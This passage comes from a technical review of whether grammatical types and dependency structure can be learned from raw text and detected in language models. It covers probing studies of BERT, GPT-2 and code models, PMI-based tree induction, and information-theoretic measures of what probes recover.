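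Probabilistic context-free grammars, which repeatedly split phrases in two with fixed probabilities, failed even this looser test. Knowing the exact probability of every sentence of three, four or five words still left infinitely many possible settings of the grammar's probabilities. The grammars became identifiable when the categories of a phrase's two parts had to be independent of each other and the sentences were long enough. But this restriction rules out the alternatives by assumption, and the text cannot show that the assumption is correct.

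For some pregroup grammars, the text may not determine which strings are sentences. Béchet, Foret and Tellier (2007), in *Learnability of Pregroup Grammars*, consider a learner that receives more and more sentences from a language and must eventually settle on a grammar that generates exactly that language. If types can be arbitrarily long, no algorithm can guarantee this, even when each word has only one type. Limiting the length of types removes this obstacle, and Deyo and Elser's nine bits impose such a limit. Even then, the learner can identify only the language, not the grammar that produced it, because several grammars can generate the same language.

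Béchet and colleagues also give the learner more information. For "loves", the learner might receive the unordered list "subject, sentence, object" and have to find only the order of these types and which ones are inverted. This makes some classes of grammar learnable, but the list is a partial label, because it already contains the base types.

A preference built into the algorithm can also help it choose a grammar. Clark and Schuler (2023), in *Categorial grammar induction from raw data*, learned a categorial grammar from child-directed speech. Adding a bias towards functions that take their argument on the right raised their score for agreement with annotated phrases from 0.33 to 0.59. That bias suits English, where verbs precede their objects and determiners precede nouns. But Clark and Schuler (2024), in *Categorial Grammar Induction with Stochastic Category Selection*, reached 0.48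 on English child-directed speech without a biased objective, by changing how the model selects its categories. So some of the earlier shortfall was probably due to the learning method, not to a lack of information in the text.

The same ambiguity arises for a language model trained only on text, since nothing in the text favours the textbook types. In the five-word lexicon, "it", "the" and "dog" belong to three different classes under every set of types, and only the internal structure of their types changes. A probe could therefore show that a model distinguishes nouns from determiners, but not whether the model builds one from the other, or which one.

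### Types in program code

The designers of a programming language decide what its types are. A whole number has the type int, a piece of text has the type string, and a function may accept one and return the other. Java programmers normally write the types out, and a type checker rejects programs that violate them, while Python programmers may leave the types out.

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) examined two models trained on code, SantaCoder and CodeLlama. They generated 90,000 small programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without. Each program defines two functions and then calls one of them without showing which. Only one accepts the argument's type, so the types determine which function is called.

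The probes were linear classifiers that read the model's vector at the hidden position. Their labels came from the program that generated the data, which knew every type, so the study needed no annotators but was fully supervised. One probe had to name the argument's type, another the type of the result, and a third the hidden function. There were eight types: four simple ones and lists of each. The table gives selectivity, the accuracy on real labels minus that on random ones, for probes trained on Python without annotations:

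| Task | Model | Same kind of Python | Java | Python with misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | SantaCoder | 85 | 73 | 76 |
| Argument type | CodeLlama | 84 | 47 | 61 |
| Result type | SantaCoder | 40 | 53 | 32 |
| Result type | CodeLlama | 44 | 45 | 32 |
| Hidden function | SantaCoder | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Hidden function | CodeLlama | 12 | 29 | 4 |

Accuracy on random labels was close to chance, so the approximate accuracy is the score plus 12.5 points for the types, or plus 50 for the functions. In the last column, variables and functions have names that suggest the wrong type.

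The transfer to Java is the best evidence that the models represent types in a similar way in both languages, especially since the Python and Java versions share no variable names or values. The misleading names lowered the scores for argument and result types but left them well above chance, so the probes did not rely on names alone. But even in unannotated Python, an argument's type is often visible in its value, as in "n = 30328", where n is clearly a whole number. A probe can succeed by detecting how numbers, strings and lists are written, which is partly the same in Java.

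Finding the result type should require more reasoning, because the model must match the argument to a function and then work out what that function returns. The probes were right a little over half the time in unannotated Python. But a probe that could read both functions' result types from the vector, without knowing which function fitted the argument, would be right at least half the time. This may be what happened, since the scores for the hidden function correspond to an accuracy of only about 54% for SantaCoder and 62% for CodeLlama.

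Scores for the result type were much higher when the probes were trained and tested on Java or annotated Python, but in that code the result type appears just before the hidden function, as in "int y = …". Gorgone and Carcassi conclude that type representations emerge even from untyped code. They did train probes on untyped code, but the training data for both models had already included Java with its types written out.

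### When a noun does not fit its context

When types don't match in ordinary language, no type checker rejects the phrase, and people often reinterpret it. "Begin" normally takes an event, but a book is an object. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that listeners understand "begin the book" as "begin reading the book". This kind of reinterpretation is called coercion. Some theories hold that the noun itself changes type, from object to event, while others hold that it keeps its type and the context supplies the event.

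Chen and Yavaş (2026), in *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings*, looked for traces of such mismatches in BERT. They collected sentences containing nouns of ten types, including food, humans, locations and activities, and labelled the sentences by hand. In 1,410 sentences the context called for the noun's own type, and 81 involved coercion, as in "I finished the pizza". In another 82, such as "Perhaps you just need a linguist", almost any type of noun would fit.

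They linked each occurrence of a noun to the ten occurrences with the most similar vectors, excluding other occurrences of the same noun so that shared word forms would not dominate the links. They needed labels to measure the neighbours' types, but not to make the links. They repeated the procedure with the noun masked, so that its vector reflected only the context.

| Vectors | Sentences | Neighbours of the noun's own type (%) | Neighbours of the type the context calls for (%) |
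|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Matching | 63 | same type |
| BERT | Coercion | 50 | 17 |
| BERT, noun hidden | Matching | 39 | same type |
| BERT, noun hidden | Coercion | 18 | 36 |

In coercion sentences, the visible noun mostly stayed close to nouns of its own type, while the hidden position was closer to the type the context required. Chen and Yavaş tentatively suggest that coerced nouns keep their type. This evidence is weak because BERT carries part of a word's starting vector through every layer, so "pizza" would probably stay near other foods even if its interpretation had shifted to an activity. The result for the hidden position is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers determined the contextual type by asking which nouns could fill the gap, and BERT was trained on a very similar task.

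Many of BERT's neighbours matched a word's topic instead of its type. Only 9% of the neighbours of "student" were humans, and most were places such as "classroom" and "school". The figure rose to 100% with a version of BERT that other researchers had trained further on word senses labelled by people. Across all matching sentences, the share of neighbours with the right type rose from 63% to 81%. Because this improvement came from the extra labels, it isn't evidence of types that BERT had learned from raw text.

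A method can also use labels in the form of a few example words. In *You Are My Type! Type Embeddings for Pre-trained Language Models*, Saeed and Papotti compute a vector for a type such as "city" and add it to BERT's input to make words of that type more likely. They compute the vector from about ten words known to belong to the type, which they took from DBpedia, a database whose entries already have types, and they tuned its strength on separate data. They write that defining the vector requires no supervised training, but the method could not choose "city" as a type without a list of cities.

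## Building dependency trees from the mutual information between words

A word's type determines what it can combine with, while dependencies link it to the words it combines with in a particular sentence. In "Several ravens flew out of their nests", for example, a dependency links "flew" to its subject "ravens". Every word except one has exactly one head, so the dependencies form a tree, in which n − 1 links connect the sentence's n words without loops.

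An old hypothesis is that words linked in a dependency tree also predict each other. Ravens fly more often than pigs do, so "ravens" makes "flew" more likely. If the hypothesis is right, an algorithm could build the tree from word statistics, without a treebank.

### Words that predict each other

The usual measure of how well two words predict each other is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares the probability of a word x when another word y is present with the probability of x in general:

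pmi(x; y) = log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)] = log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is defined for a single pair of words, and mutual information is its average over all pairs. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* (Yuret, 1998) gives the example of "Northern Ireland". One of these words carries 12.6 bits of information on its own, a probability of about 1 in 6,200. When the other word is known, this falls to 1.48 bits, a probability of about 36%. The PMI is the difference, 11.12 bits.

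Yuret assumed that the strongest attractions are between grammatically related words. For one example sentence, predicting each word from a related word took 49.85 bits in total, while predicting each word from the one before it took 62.34 bits.

In *Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information*, Futrell, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested whether syntactically linked words share more mutual information than unlinked words the same distance apart. They used 320 million words of automatically parsed web text, but this was too little to measure mutual information between word forms. When they shuffled the heads and dependents, which should have reduced the mutual information to zero, the estimate stayed above zero. They therefore replaced the words with parts of speech or with clusters of similar words, and found that linked pairs shared more information than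 unlinked ones.

Their reason is that a linguist who decides that "the" depends on "car" is choosing the word that best explains where "the" can occur. If linguists always choose heads this way, the correct trees are those with the highest mutual information between heads and dependents.

But even if linked words share more information on average, they may not be the strongest pairs in a given sentence. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang and Hashimoto, 2021) notes that earlier parsers based on PMI scored close to chance. One weakness of PMI is that it ignores the rest of the sentence. "Crows" is the subject of "retreated" in "I see that the crows retreated" but not in "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated", yet the two words have the same PMI in both.

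### Masking one word, then two

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used language models to bring in the context. Their models are now old, but the experiment is still a clear test of the hypothesis. BERT learned to predict masked words from the words around them, so it can estimate how likely a word is both when another word is visible and when that word is masked too. The contextualised PMI of words i and j is

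CPMI(w_i; w_j) = log₂ [p(w_i | all other words) / p(w_i | all other words except w_j)].

To use invented probabilities, BERT might give "realistic" a probability of 0.008 in "That theory is realistic" when only that word is masked, and 0.001 when "theory" is masked as well. Leaving "theory" unmasked makes "realistic" eight times as likely, so the score is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

PMI is symmetric, so the same calculation in the other direction, from "realistic" to "theory", should also give 3 bits. But BERT's training doesn't force its predictions to be consistent in this way, and the second score might be 2. Hoover and colleagues add the two scores, which gives 5 here. Using only one direction gave very similar results.

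Suppose the six pairs in the sentence have these totals:

| Pair | Score | Linked in the treebank's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| theory – realistic | 5 | yes |
| theory – is | 4 | no |
| That – theory | 3 | yes |
| is – realistic | 2 | yes |
| That – is | 1 | no |
| That – realistic | 0 | no |

The algorithm looks for the tree without crossing links that has the highest total score. Here the three strongest pairs connect all four words, so they form the tree. Two of its three links are correct, which gives an accuracy of 0.67. This measure ignores the direction of a link and its name, such as "subject".

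Joining each word to the next, without any model, would also get two links right. Under a scheme that makes "is" the head of both "theory" and "realistic", this baseline would get all three right. A method therefore has to beat it before its score is strong evidence that the method captures syntax.

### Results on newspaper text

Hoover and colleagues built trees for 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. They also computed PMI without context using Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word form fixed vectors.

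| Method | Share of all links found | Links between neighbours found | Longer links found | Proposed longer links that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Word2Vec | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| XLNet base | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| BERT base | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| BERT large | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DistilBERT | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
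| Joining neighbours | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |

Context clearly helps, since most of the language models beat Word2Vec. But none of them beats simply linking each word to the next. BERT large comes close mainly because it also tends to link neighbouring words, and 49% of the correct links are between neighbours. On longer links, it is barely better than a random tree.

XLNet and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, find about a quarter of the longer links, so their scores contain some information that word order alone does not supply. XLNet learned to predict words in random orders, which Hoover and colleagues suggest may have made it more sensitive to distant words. Part of the overall scores may still come from getting link lengths roughly right, since random trees whose links had the same lengths as the correct ones scored 0.37.

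XLNet base improved most over joining neighbours on links between a verb or adjective and the main word of a clause that completes it, such as "wants" and "leave" in "She wants to leave". It found 43% of these links, compared with 7% for joining neighbours. For direct objects, it found 47%, compared with 21%. However, no model found more than half of the longer links of any kind.

The results do depend on how the method treats negative mutual information, which means that one word makes the other less likely. The algorithm normally avoids linking such words. Ignoring the minus signs raised the transformer models' scores by one to three points, to 0.50 for DistilBERT. Hoover and colleagues didn't make this their main method because it links words that tend not to occur together, contrary to the hypothesis.

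They also ran multilingual BERT on 1,000 sentences translated into 20 languages. Its trees scored higher than simply joining neighbouring words in only six languages (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), and by at most four points. They tied in Czech and Russian and scored lower in the other twelve. In Japanese, the model's trees scored 0.34, against 0.48 for joining neighbours. A researcher studying a language without a treebank would therefore have no good reason to prefer the model's trees.

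Better prediction did not produce better trees either. The trees scored no higher on sentences that a model predicted confidently. During training, one BERT model's trees were best after 100,000 steps, although its predictions kept improving until about a million.

### Two controls

The low scores might mean that these models had learned little syntax. To check, Hoover and colleagues applied the method to three smaller models that read from left to right. An ordinary network scored 0.44, as did ON-LSTM, whose design favours nested phrases. A version of ON-LSTM also trained to reconstruct the treebank's own trees scored 0.45.

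If teaching a model the trees does not change its score, a low score is poor evidence that a model lacks syntax. The comparison is limited because these models had much less training data than BERT and could use only the words before the masked one.

The other control addresses an old objection that words carry too much meaning for their co-occurrences to show grammar. "Realistic" may occur with "theory" because of what the words mean, while the grammar requires only an adjective and a noun. Hoover and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the part of speech at a masked position, then computed the same ratio using the probability of the correct part of speech instead of the probability of the word.

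BERT base scored 0.48 this way, about the same as before, and XLNet base fell from 0.45 to 0.36. A second kind of probe, designed to discard information irrelevant to the tag, gave scores between 0.36 and 0.41. Even with gold tags used to train the probe and to choose the tag at each position, none of these scores beat joining neighbouring words. The underlying models had still learned to predict words, so a model trained only on sequences of tags might give a different result, but the researchers considered training one impractical.

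### Averaging over possible words

Zhang and Hashimoto ran a very similar experiment at the same time and drew a more hopeful conclusion. CPMI depends on the particular words in the sentence, but they averaged the score over many words that BERT predicted as likely in the two positions, to estimate the conditional mutual information between the positions.

Conditioning on the rest of the sentence should remove associations that come only from a shared topic, leaving more direct connections between words. For example, "doctor" and "hospital" are likely to appear in the same text, but if the other words already make it clear that the text is about medicine, seeing one doesn't help BERT much in predicting the other.

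Averaging gives a small but real advantage. On 389 sentences of at most ten words, it found 58.7% of the links, compared with 52.4% without it and 54.1% for joining neighbouring words. Hoover and colleagues, who did not use averaging, got almost the same results as these last two on the same sentences, with 52% for BERT base and 53% for joining neighbouring words.

Accuracy varied with the type of link. Averaging found 59% of direct objects, about twice as many as joining neighbours, and 43% of links between coordinated words such as "A" and "B" in "A and B", compared with 8% for joining neighbours. It did worse on the parts of a number and on conjunctions. In one sentence it linked "or" to "either" instead of to the word it is linked to in the treebank. "Either" and "or" clearly predict each other, and Zhang and Hashimoto attribute such cases to a different definition of dependence rather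 than a failure to measure it.

### Whether the scores follow meaning

The mismatch probably arises because these scores largely follow associations in meaning. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, provide evidence from the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a model that reads from left to right. They removed the contribution of one earlier word at a time and measured the change in the log probability of the next word.

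They then examined how the most influential words were related to the words they helped to predict. Ordinary PMI explained more of the influence than dependencies did, as when "wedding" helped to predict "groom", but dependencies explained some of the remainder.

Oh and Schuler used the influence scores to pick out linked words and were correct 56.2% of the time, compared with 29.2% for picking random earlier words in the sentence. Accuracy was highest for adjectives and compound nouns (over 80%), which usually stand close to the noun they modify. Without a baseline that simply links each word to its neighbour, it is hard to tell how much of the 56.2% reflects syntax.

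If meaning were the whole explanation, replacing words with parts of speech should have raised the scores, so redundancy may also be a cause. In "these two dogs", "two" depends on "dogs", but masking "two" hardly changes how likely a model is to predict a plural noun, because "these" already requires one. A contextualised score measures only the information a word adds to the rest of the sentence, so it can miss a dependency that the model represents.

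### Measuring changes in vectors instead of probabilities

A model may also hold syntax in its vectors that the probability of a single word doesn't reveal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, had already used the same two steps of masking, but compared the vectors BERT computed at the masked position. The impact of word j on word i is

f(i, j) = ‖h_i(i masked) − h_i(i and j masked)‖,

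the distance between the two vectors. They also tried the change in the probability of the correct word, which is close to CPMI but subtracts the probabilities instead of taking the logarithm of their ratio. The table gives the percentage of words attached to the correct head, so here direction counts.

| Method | Short newspaper sentences | 1,000 sentences of mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between vectors | 58.6 | 41.7 |
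| Change in probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Always choosing the next word as head | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

Vectors scored six to eight points higher than probabilities with the same model and sentences. Ignoring the direction of links, the vectors found 52.1% of them in the mixed text, compared with 39.9% for joining neighbouring words. On the same collection, Hoover and colleagues' CPMI method scored only one point above joining neighbouring words, though they used multilingual BERT.

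This supports the idea that vectors hold syntactic information that word probabilities don't capture, but the trees are far from the treebank's. Wu and colleagues also gave every method, including the baselines, the correct root of each sentence, the one word with no head. Their reviewers found the results underwhelming. Wu and colleagues answered that their scores are a lower bound on what BERT has learned, and that its syntax need not match a human scheme. For example, their method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", as some schemes do.

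One attempt to show that BERT's trees are useful was to give them to a program that classifies opinions in reviews. For laptop reviews, the program was right 75.99% of the time with BERT's trees and 76.08% with an ordinary parser's. For restaurant reviews, the figures were 81.21% and 80.98%. But using only the distance between words, with no tree, the program was right 75.23% of the time for laptops and 81.12% for restaurants, so the experiment is weak evidence of the quality of either set of trees.

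Supervised probes recover much more. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained a linear map so that the squared distance between two words' vectors matched the number of links between them in the correct tree. On the newspaper sentences that Hoover and colleagues used, the probe found 78% of the links with GPT-2's vectors and a higher share with BERT's. It was trained on about 800,000 correct links, so its accuracy is partly due to the labels. It too became less accurate as the distance between words increased.

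*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models and found that probing results did not predict how well the models handled particular grammatical constructions. The gap between BERT's vectors and its word predictions may be an example of a more general gap between the syntax a probe can find in a model and how the model behaves.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the *Wall Street Journal* test on a current large model. Most such models read from left to right, so they cannot use the words after a gap as BERT does. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) used a different measure of interaction between pairs of words on both BERT and GPT-2, and found that the two models respond differently to syntax. The results from BERT may therefore not hold for current large models.

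Comparing a model's predictions with and without a word masked still has other uses. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) makes this comparison with BERT to estimate how much a reader has to keep in memory. The method also suits masked diffusion models, newer language models that start from masked text and fill in several words at once. Filling in two words together is risky if they depend on each other, so *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how much revealing one word would change the prediction of another.

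Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, estimated the mutual information between pairs of positions in Sudoku puzzles and proteins, and recovered known structural constraints in both. The rules of Sudoku forbid two cells in the same row from holding the same number, so their values should show strong statistical dependence. Grammar rarely restricts particular pairs of words so tightly, so the method may not work on sentences.

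A treebank test of these models would also have to deal with inconsistent probabilities, the problem that made BERT's scores differ by direction. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) studied four masked diffusion models and found that Dream-instruct's predictions were especially inconsistent on prose. Scores computed from such predictions are not exactly mutual information, so a poor match with the treebank could come from the model's estimates even if the old hypothesis were true.

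## Measuring how much BERT's vectors say about grammar

A trained probe finds more of the correct dependencies than masking does, and masking finds more in BERT's vectors than in its word predictions. Each result depends on both what the vectors contain and how well the method reads them. Pimentel and colleagues tried to measure only what the vectors contain, in bits. They proved that, on this measure, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Their experiments use gold labels, but the proof limits any claim about the amount of information in a model's vectors, including claims based on methods without labels.

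### A probe's errors give a lower bound

The mutual information between a word's tag T and its vector R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Counting the tags in a treebank gives a good estimate of H(T), the uncertainty without the vector. The remaining uncertainty, H(T | R), is harder to estimate because it depends on the true probability p(t | r) of each tag given the vector, which nobody knows. A trained probe supplies an approximation, q(t | r). Its cross-entropy is

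H_q(T | R) = −E[log₂ q(t | r)],

where E is the average over words and t is each word's correct tag. Since −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q), taking the average of both sides gives

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from SyntDEC's loss, which is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore never below H(T | R), so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

In the earlier example of two clusters, one was 80% nouns and the other 80% verbs, and the mutual information was 0.28 bits. A probe that gives the more common class in each cluster a probability of 0.8 recovers all 0.28 bits. A probe that gives it 0.6 has a cross-entropy of 0.85 bits and recovers only 0.15 bits, and an overconfident probe that gives it 0.95 recovers 0.08 bits. All three classify 80% of the words correctly, so accuracy does not distinguish them.

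Apart from sampling error, every probe gives an estimate that is too low, so the highest estimate is the closest. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex it is. This conflicts with the common preference for simple probes and with the use of control tasks, which penalise probes for memorising. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with different settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

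### Why the vectors contain what the sentence contains

The theorem rests on the data-processing inequality. For any function f,

I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X).

Computing something from data can lose information but cannot add any. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does.

They could contain less if different sentences received the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues assume that this never happens, and that every word in every sentence has a vector of its own. BERT then has an inverse, BERT⁻¹, which recovers the sentence from its vectors. Applying the inequality first to BERT and then to its inverse gives

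I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal.

The proof does not depend on BERT's training. As Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing*, giving each sentence a unique whole number would preserve the same mutual information, although the number would be useless to a linguist. The theorem also makes it pointless to compare layers by the total information in their vectors. If the last layer's vectors identify the sentence, every earlier layer's vectors must too, because BERT computes the last layer from them.

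Probes usually read one word's vector, while the theorem concerns the vectors of the whole sentence. But the assumption makes each vector unique, so the vector of "love" would also identify its sentence. A perfect probe could then measure how much information about the tag T this vector adds to the word form W. That amount would be I(T; S | W), the information that the rest of the sentence gives about the tag once the word is known. It depends only on the language, so it would be the same for any model with unique vectors.

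### What the assumption ignores

Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to have exactly the same vector. They set aside the finite precision of numbers stored on a computer. A vector of 768 such numbers has only finitely many possible values, so with an unlimited supply of sentences, some would have to share a vector.

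Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a similar assumption for models that read from left to right. Two different prompts can share a final vector only if the model's parameters lie in a set with zero volume. Randomly initialized parameters fall outside this set with probability one, and ordinary training does not move them into it. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, and it too assumes exact arithmetic.

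Their tests suggest that finite precision rarely matters in practice. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, using the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2, but left recovering a prompt from its last vector alone to future work. Coarser rounding, however, can give different prompts the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models when the vectors were rounded to 8 bits per number, but a modest number at 4 bits.

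The theorem also doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found were 0.001 apart. They count as completely distinct in a calculation of mutual information, which places no limit on the data or computing power available to distinguish them. A probe trained on a few thousand words may be unable to tell them apart.

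### Gains over context-free vectors

Although the theorem fixes the total, Pimentel and colleagues still wanted to estimate how much context contributes. They used a control function c, which turns a word's vector back into its word form and then looks up a context-free vector for that form. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The gain in information about T from using BERT's vector R instead of the context-free vector c(R) cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. It equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | c(R)), which is the information R adds about T once c(R) is known.

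They estimated both terms with probes on eleven languages, using multilingual BERT and the Universal Dependencies treebanks. The context-free vectors came from fastText, an older method that gives each word form one vector. The table shows the uncertainty about parts of speech in bits and the gains as percentages of the uncertainty without any vector.

| Language | Training words | No vector | With fastText | With BERT | Gain, parts of speech (%) | Gain, dependency labels (%) |
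|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.8 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
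| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −3.5 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

BERT improves on fastText for parts of speech in only five languages. For dependency labels, it improves on it in all eleven, but by at most about 12%. In that task, the probe received the vectors of a word and its correct head, and only had to label the link between them.

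Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than fastText, a simple baseline. But their percentages understate the difference, because fastText leaves little uncertainty for BERT to remove. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and BERT removes 0.55 bits of it. For English parts of speech, BERT removes about two-fifths of what fastText leaves.

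A further comparison shows how much the estimates depend on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues also gave each word form a random vector, which changed only as the probe trained. For English parts of speech, the random vectors left 0.64 bits of uncertainty, while fastText left 0.39. In theory, the two kinds of vector contain the same information as long as each identifies the word form. The 0.25-bit difference must therefore come from how easily the probe could use them, and it is larger than BERT's gain over fastText.

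### Why some gains are negative

The estimated gain is the difference between two cross-entropies, each of which is too high by its own probe's error:

estimated gain = G + (error of the fastText probe) − (error of the BERT probe).

The estimated gain is negative when the BERT probe's error exceeds the other probe's by more than the true gain. The estimate for Turkish is −0.13 bits so, leaving aside sampling error, the BERT probe's error must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the other's. The positive estimates can also be wrong. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on its own entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds can be above or below the true gain.

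Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Treebank size cannot be the only cause, since Marathi has the smallest treebank and a positive gain, while Finnish has more than fifty times as many words and a negative gain. Another possible cause is that fastText had separate vectors for each language, while one BERT model covered all eleven.

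They suggest that researchers should instead study how easily a probe can extract a property, meaning how little data or computation it needs. Two proposals from 2020 and one from 2021 describe ways to measure this.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the vectors and their gold labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If both have the same trained probe, the sender needs only −log₂ q bits for a label to which the probe gives probability q. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe, so the message also has to convey the probe.

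Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways. The variational code pays for the probe's weights θ directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)].

Here x_i is a vector and y_i its label. α is the distribution over the probe's weights fixed before training, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the description length of the probe, which is short if the weights need little precision, and the second is the description length of the labels.

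The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, and they retrain after every block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_θi(labels in block i + 1).

Suppose each of eight words has one of two tags. Encoding the first two labels takes 1 bit each. If the probe then assigns the next two correct labels a probability of 0.7, they take about 0.51 bits each, and if it assigns the last four 0.9, they take about 0.15 bits each. The code is shorter when the probe needs fewer examples to learn the tags, and here it totals about 3.6 bits instead of 8.

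Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using real parts of speech and the random tags from Hewitt and Liang's control task. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (context-free) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

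At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code because the probe had to memorise them. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Ranking the layers by code length gave the same order with five different seeds, whereas ranking them by accuracy sometimes put layer 2 above layer 1.

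The method therefore corrects a weakness of accuracy, which does not measure the effort needed to reach a good score. Researchers must still choose the kind of probe, and either the distribution α or the block sizes and training procedure. The ten settings all used networks with one or two hidden layers, so they do not show whether a linear probe would give the same ranking.

Voita and Titov subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final probe from the length of the online code, and interpret the difference as the description length of the probe itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this by proving that the difference is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters.

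### Information that a limited reader can use

An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this limit into the definition of information. They choose a family V of functions that the reader may use, such as all linear probes, and define

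H_V(T | R) = the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach,

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy without the vector.

Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. Decrypting a message increases the information an ordinary reader can use, and BERT can likewise make a sentence's grammar more usable. This gives probing a purpose again, because two layers with the same mutual information can differ in usable information. Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information if the family of predictors is not too complex.

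The result depends on which family the researcher chooses. If V contains every possible function, usable information becomes mutual information and the theorem applies again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. Choosing a linear family, for example, tests whether a linear probe is enough to read the property.

Hewitt and colleagues also change how a probe measures the gain over context-free vectors. A vector that recorded a word's part of speech only when the word form does not determine it would score worse on its own than a context-free vector, because most words are unambiguous. Subtracting the two scores would then give a negative gain. They instead train one probe on both vectors together and another on the context-free vector alone. The difference in scores measures what the contextual vector adds, and it can be negative only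 through estimation error.

Using linear probes, they found that simple subtraction gave part-of-speech gains of 0.20 bits at ELMo's first contextual layer and 0.16 at its second. Their method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers came from information that the context-free vector already held. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. This may partly explain why parts of speech are harder to find by clustering in BERT's upper layers.

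### Information after a given number of examples

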